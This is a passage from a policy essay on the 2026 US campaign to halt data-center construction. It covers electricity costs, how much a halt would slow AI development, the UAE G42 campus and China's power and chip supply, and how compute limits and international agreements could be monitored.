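The campaign unites people who seldom agree. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) welcomes a movement in which conservative farmers in Michigan and suburban homeowners in Missouri oppose the same companies that the left does. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) puts Sanders on the same side as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

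Ratepayers mainly want lower bills. Residents near proposed sites want less noise and pollution and a say in what companies build, which lower bills wouldn't give them. Environmental groups also object to water use and to gas plants built for AI. After the midterms, Free Press Action's petition *Tell the Incoming Congress* called for a national halt and "real guardrails to protect communities," citing polluted waterways and energy costs.

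Construction unions have generally supported data centers because building them employs their members, while unions in other industries worry that AI will replace workers. The moratorium bill promises union jobs at sites built after the halt, but construction workers would lose work as soon as the halt began.

AI-safety advocates want time to learn how to control advanced systems, and a few see the halt as a way to get it. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who has long warned about superintelligence, argued that it would be foolhardy to continue before learning how to control AI. The bill's findings are mostly about AI and cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that it will wipe out humanity. Sanders also tied the halt to AI safety in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, where he defended local complaints about land, water and electricity but said they weren't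 the only concerns.

### Lowering bills without a halt

Congress could address the ratepayers' complaint without slowing AI. In February 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act. According to *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources* (Davidson, 2026), the act would require data centers to get their power from sources separate from the grid. Newsweek reported that they would also have to publish their current and expected utility use.

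Separate power plants would keep data centers out of capacity auctions and spare households the cost of new lines. They might still raise bills a little by increasing demand for gas. The result could be worse for neighbors, since more sites would be like xAI's plant in Southaven. Off-grid sites would also not be subject to the grid rules that could help an AI overseer, and the public disclosures would only partly make up for the loss of those rules.

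A milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, passed the House in September. It would force state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the electricity they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected to a quick Senate vote on September 17. Hawley and Blumenthal used the opening to request a hearing on the GRID Act (Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya, *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills*, 2026). Democrats argued that the House bill didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

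Companies have also made voluntary promises to cover the costs their data centers impose on the grid. Microsoft pledged in January 2026 to accept electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta and others joined it in a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid equipment their sites need. To protect other customers, companies would have to add new generation as well as pay for grid equipment, because a data center that pays only for its own substation still raises the auction price for everyone else.

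The companies could probably afford full compensation. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, so the $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year that the market monitor attributed to data centers comes to between $650,000 and $930,000 per megawatt. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt. Paying less than a tenth of that to avoid a construction freeze would be a good deal for developers, and it would remove the grievance that most ratepayers share.

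### Would ratepayers leave?

Polls suggest that some, but not all, of the opposition to data centers would remain if electricity bills fell. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed new data centers in their community. Mother Jones reports a Pew poll in which nearly 40% thought data centers were bad for home energy costs. If the two polls are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans oppose a local data center without believing that data centers raise bills, though this estimate is rough because the polls used different questions.

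Many of those people presumably object to the building and wouldn't mind a training run in another state. But concern about AI itself is also widespread. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good. This is good evidence that people support regulation in general, but not that voters would accept higher costs or a weaker economy to limit training.

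The November elections were a clearer test of opposition to construction. According to Greenwood, the election reference site Ballotpedia counted 47 local measures on data centers that voters had decided by November 4, and voters favored tighter controls in 46 of them. Texas elected as governor Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned on reining in data centers. In Michigan, however, the Republican Mike Rogers backed a moratorium and lost his Senate race. These results don't show how voters would choose if their bills stopped rising.

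Politicians are more cautious about pausing AI itself. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders' proposal to pause the technology. None embraced it, but almost none criticized it. The guarantee on rates that Hawley demands may be closer to what Congress would trade for an end to the halt.

### How much a halt would slow AI

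A national halt would restrict new computing capacity much more than the local ones do. The United States will have about 79,500 MW of data centers operating by the end of 2027, according to the forecast behind NERC's rules. If SemiAnalysis is right that 38,000 MW will open in 2027, a halt on January 1 of that year would leave about 41,500 MW, a little over half the forecast total. The two forecasts may not count the same sites.

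Even 41,500 MW can power a lot of computing. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s needs about 260 MW, or 0.6% of that capacity. A halt therefore wouldn't stop anyone from crossing the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would hinder construction of the much larger campuses that developers want next.

Better algorithms would offset part of the loss. Suppose they let developers do three times as much with the same chips each year, as Parshall assumes, while construction would have multiplied capacity by 1.9. Without a halt, effective computing would grow 5.7-fold in a year. With one it would grow threefold, a level that developers would otherwise have reached in seven or eight months. The delay is

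12 months × ln(1.9) ÷ [ln(1.9) + ln(3)] ≈ 4.4 months

If the canceled sites would have had chips twice as efficient as existing ones, the delay would be nearly six months. The delay could be longer if a shortage of chips slowed research on algorithms. But if the law let companies put new chips in existing buildings, much of the delay could disappear. Replacing H100s with GB200s gives about 1.9 times the computing for the same power, an increase as large as the year's construction would have provided.

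Purser's essay *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Purser expects a full year's freeze to delay frontier AI by only "a matter of months," because existing data centers would keep running and companies would shift money into research. Developers could also build abroad, as they did in Malaysia and its neighbors when Singapore paused construction from 2019 to 2022. The export ban is meant to prevent this, but Purser thinks it would waste US influence over the chip supply on labor and environmental demands unrelated to AI safety.

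Supporters can reply that a few months are useful if Congress uses them. A halt would also change the industry's incentives, because companies now gain when AI laws are delayed, but under the bill they couldn't build until Congress passed some. This is the best argument for the bill as compute governance, although the industry might find it easier to lobby for repeal than for AI laws. Sanders has announced a separate bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, in cooperation with other countries. Unlike the construction bill, it would address training directly.

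### Whether the alliance helps AI safety

The LessWrong essay treats the political effects as a bigger concern than the short delay. Many opponents of data centers are angry about water and energy use, and the essay considers much of their case wrong. If the public comes to see AI safety as part of a left-wing environmental campaign, later proposals for compute governance may lose Republican votes they need. The essay favors a treaty against superintelligence, with international monitoring of data centers, but allows that the bill could do some good by making a pause thinkable, ideally without passing.

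The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but shares the concern that partisan language could break up the coalition. Hawley's conversion is some evidence against this, since he joined months after two of the best-known figures on the left had endorsed the idea. But he is only one senator, and he dropped the safety conditions.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, consider local complaints legitimate but worry that a focus on buildings distracts from the power AI companies are gaining over the economy and politics. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.) Omaar goes further in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, arguing that none of the bill's stated concerns justifies stopping construction.

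Others in the AI-safety community would join the campaign and try to change its demands. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* suggests adding clauses on untested AI models to local data-center bans and ballot measures. It argues that the clauses would get people to think about what an untested model is, even if courts might strike them down. A skeptical reply points out that a local ban helps a resident who dislikes the noise but may only move the computing to a place with weaker rules.

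A reader of Purser's article makes the more modest case for the alliance that people who came to a meeting about water or jobs may listen to someone who takes those concerns seriously and then raises the risks of AI. That seems plausible, but AI-safety groups would still have to get a measure into law before ratepayers settled for cheaper electricity. New York may be a good place to try, because it is writing permanent rules for large sites during its pause. Requiring each site to disclose its chips and its largest training runs would cost the state little, and the requirement could stay in force after construction resumed.

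## Power-rich countries: the UAE campus and China's grid

If Congress halted data-center construction, developers could build abroad, most likely in countries with plenty of electricity and governments that want the investment. The United Arab Emirates and China are the most important cases. Both can build power plants quickly, but the UAE makes no advanced AI chips and China makes too few. The US government controls much of the remaining supply.

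### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. With Nvidia's GB200 servers, a site that size could do about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision, which is 190 times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. At 8-bit precision, it could do roughly twice as much. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

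The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1,000 MW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus's computing is reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. According to Maccioni, G42 said in 2025 that it was discussing the campus's other 4,000 MW with more US companies.

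Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished only two buildings, for the first 200 MW, or 4% of the planned total. In early December 2026, about 19 months after the campus was announced, commissioning, the testing before a site opens, was just starting. xAI's temporary power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 364 MW to 1,702 MW in ten months, so a developer who needed power quickly would have done better there.

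War has also made the Gulf a riskier place to build. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection, but they think G42 will spread the rest over several sites, possibly with some underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

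### Where the power would come from

At its full capacity of 5,000 MW, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The plan is to supply it with nuclear, solar and gas power. Abu Dhabi doesn't have that much spare capacity, so much of the power will have to come from new plants.

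Two power projects are due in 2027, according to MEES, an energy newsletter. One is a 1,000 MW gas plant costing about $980 million, which has a 24-year contract with Ewec, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity. The other, by the state-owned developer Masdar, combines solar panels and batteries to deliver 1,000 MW around the clock. Masdar plans about 5,200 MW of panels because they produce nothing at night. The gas plant is partly meant to support the solar project, so the two together probably won't provide a steady 2,000 MW for AI. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* reports that the next phase of the Barakah nuclear plant could slip by a year or two.

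The UAE benefits less from spare power than from how easily it can add capacity. The state owns the main power companies, and the official in charge of the campus belongs to the ruling family. The same arrangement would make it easy for the UAE to cut power to a data center, but the United States couldn't count on the UAE to do so.

### What the United States asked for in return for chips

A rack of 72 GB200 chips uses about 145 kW, or 2 kW per chip, so filling the campus's 5,000 MW would take around 2.5 million chips. The partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. At that rate, filling the campus would take five years, and the oldest chips would need replacing soon afterwards.

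G42 has made several concessions to get U.S. chips. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42, provided the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish those requirements.

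G42 then announced a system to track chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told a House committee in February that the system could show US policymakers whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. The system may not be working yet. A joint statement after a March meeting said G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" a shared view of the clusters (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

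US officials worry mainly about access by China, but G42's monitoring could also help enforce a compute threshold. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42 can see changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. Few other data-center operators have advertised monitoring so close to what a compute regulator would want. But G42 controls the sensors, so a regulator would need some way to check them.

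In July 2026, the United States loosened its rules on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight US companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, receive the chips there without a license. Other buyers in the UAE still need one. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that restrictions on particular uses and users still apply. The rule does not limit megawatts or the size of a training run.

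Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return. It kept strong leverage, because the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. To keep the approval, they must become US companies or apply again. TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

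Washington can stop the UAE campus from growing by refusing to approve more chips, however much gas and sunshine the country has. It has much less control over chips that have already arrived, which will run for years without further approval. It also has to be willing to use its leverage. At the February hearing, Democrats asked about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun that had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the purchase and the approvals were connected, and there has been no finding of improper conduct.

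### China's lead in electricity

China is adding far more generating capacity than the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported about 429,000 MW of new capacity in 2024, while EIA counted 48,600 MW in the United States, including batteries. In 2025, the figures were roughly 540,000 MW and 53,000 MW.

These totals exaggerate the difference in usable power, because more than four-fifths of China's 2024 additions were wind and solar, which run at full output only part of the time. But China's electricity consumption rose by about 630 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is more than the 485 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centers used in 2025.

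The Chinese government also influences where data centers go. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which began in 2022, it designated eight national computing hubs, several of them in western and northern provinces with cheap land and power. Training AI models suits remote sites because customers aren't waiting for an instant reply.

Good sites don't guarantee that data centers will be used, though. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese news outlets, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Many local governments and investors had built data centers without the right chips, expertise or customers.

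Some provinces also subsidize power. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had offered to cut power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. The discounts could lower the price to about 5.6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Technology companies had complained that Chinese chips used 30% to 50% more electricity for the same output than Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits.

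### The same training run on Nvidia and Huawei chips

A 10^27 FLOP run shows how far cheap power can make up for worse chips. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's GB200 rack with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips. The table uses SemiAnalysis's figures for 16-bit arithmetic and assumes that both systems run at 40% of peak speed for 90 days.

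| | Nvidia GB200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per system | 72 | 384 |
| Peak operations per second, per system | 1.8 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Rated power per system | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Systems needed | 1,790 | 1,070 |
| Chips needed | 129,000 | 412,000 |
| Total rated power | 259 MW | 599 MW |
| Electricity cost | $45 million at 8 cents | $73 million at 5.6 cents |

(Rated power is close to what a whole site with efficient cooling would use.)

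The Huawei run needs 3.2 times as many chips and 2.3 times as much power. The extra 340 MW would be a serious problem for a developer waiting in PJM's queue, but it is about 0.5% of one year's growth in China's average demand. The extra $28 million is also small compared with the cost of the chips. China can therefore easily use less efficient chips, provided it has enough of them.

Getting 412,000 chips is harder. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. At that planned rate, the run would use two-thirds of a year's output for three months, and other Chinese companies would want the same chips for inference.

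Cheap electricity does little to relieve the chip shortage. It makes old chips worth running for longer, but a developer with too few chips still needs more time to train a model.

The comparison probably understates Huawei's disadvantage. Nvidia's chips can also train at 8-bit precision, which roughly halves the number of chips and the power needed, but the 910C wasn't designed for the 8-bit format developers use. Huawei's software is also less mature, so a real training run might fall short of 40%. At 30%, it would need about 550,000 chips and 800 MW. Huawei has since announced more capable chips, though, so the difference may now be smaller.

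### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can also get US chips legally in some cases. Baker McKenzie explains that a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China, including Nvidia's H200. The seller has to certify, among other things, that enough chips remain available in the United States.

Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, the Commerce Department issued guidance clarifying that those subsidiaries need licenses too. The guidance did not require legitimate data-center operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

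A company can rent computing over the internet without owning any chips. The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The effect on Chinese developers could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The estimate comes from unnamed sources, and a company hurt by a rule has some reason to exaggerate. Still, Chinese labs probably wouldn't rent Nvidia chips abroad if cheap power at home were enough.

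The November rule depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are, which also weakens the argument that limits only move computing elsewhere. A compute threshold could work similarly. If US law applied to every large training run by a US developer, OpenAI couldn't escape it by training in Abu Dhabi. Enforcement would depend on data-center operators knowing their customers, who could use shell companies to hide their identity, and it wouldn't extend to runs on Huawei chips.

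### The energy race in US politics

The contrast between Chinese and American power construction has become a popular argument in Washington, mostly among people who want to build more.

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" with China and asked the government to commit to 100,000 MW of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the United States was adding. The following month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. He later softened the remark. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it gains if politicians see electricity as a more important constraint than chips.

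Doug Burgum, now interior secretary, warned at his January 2025 confirmation hearing that the United States would lose the AI race to China without more baseload power, which comes from plants that can run around the clock. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to look for places where coal plants could supply AI data centers, and the coal industry's main trade group welcomed his orders on coal. Constellation's chief executive argued against making data centers wait for new power plants, citing competition with China. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States must build more computing in the Gulf to stay ahead of China.

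These groups are right that China can add power much faster, but chips are currently the tighter constraint on Chinese developers, so it doesn't follow that the United States is about to lose. Faster power growth in China is also a weak argument against a cap on training, because a government could approve power plants quickly and still limit what developers do with the largest clusters. A unilateral cap would give up some of the US lead, but how much depends more on the cap and on how well export controls work than on Chinese power plants.

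The argument about an energy race could become stronger if China learns to make enough good chips. Electricity would then be the main limit on its AI computing, and the United States would have lost its leverage.

### Whether state-owned grids would make an agreement easier to check

An international agreement would reduce the incentive to move computing, and state ownership of the grid might make compliance easier to verify. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of China's electricity, and the government has already used State Grid to look for cryptocurrency mines. In Abu Dhabi, an inspector could start with Ewec and the state-owned network company. The United States has around 3,000 utilities, many of them private, and a federal search of their customer records might be challenged in court.

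But a government that owns the grid can also falsify the grid's data, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies partly on each side's intelligence agencies. Falsifying records would probably be harder in the United States, because a private utility, its customers and a state regulator may all have copies. The US government does run classified sites, however.

Foreign governments can find some large sites without data from the grid. Iran released a video with a map of Stargate UAE's location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight," before the location was publicly known. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. For a campus that large, inspectors could compare satellite images with the electricity records they receive. If the images showed signs of a large load that was missing from the records, the inspectors would have a reason to demand a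 visit.

The UAE's response to the attacks would make such checks harder. Several smaller sites are harder to spot than one huge campus, and satellites can see less of a data center inside a mountain, though it still has to get rid of its heat. Other governments may also protect their data centers from missiles, and they could do so without meaning to hide anything from inspectors.

At declared sites, a meter that the inspectors own would be better evidence than a utility's records. G42 has offered to let US officials see inside its data centers because it wants American chips. China would presumably want to see inside American sites in return, and US companies have so far resisted giving even their own government that much detail.
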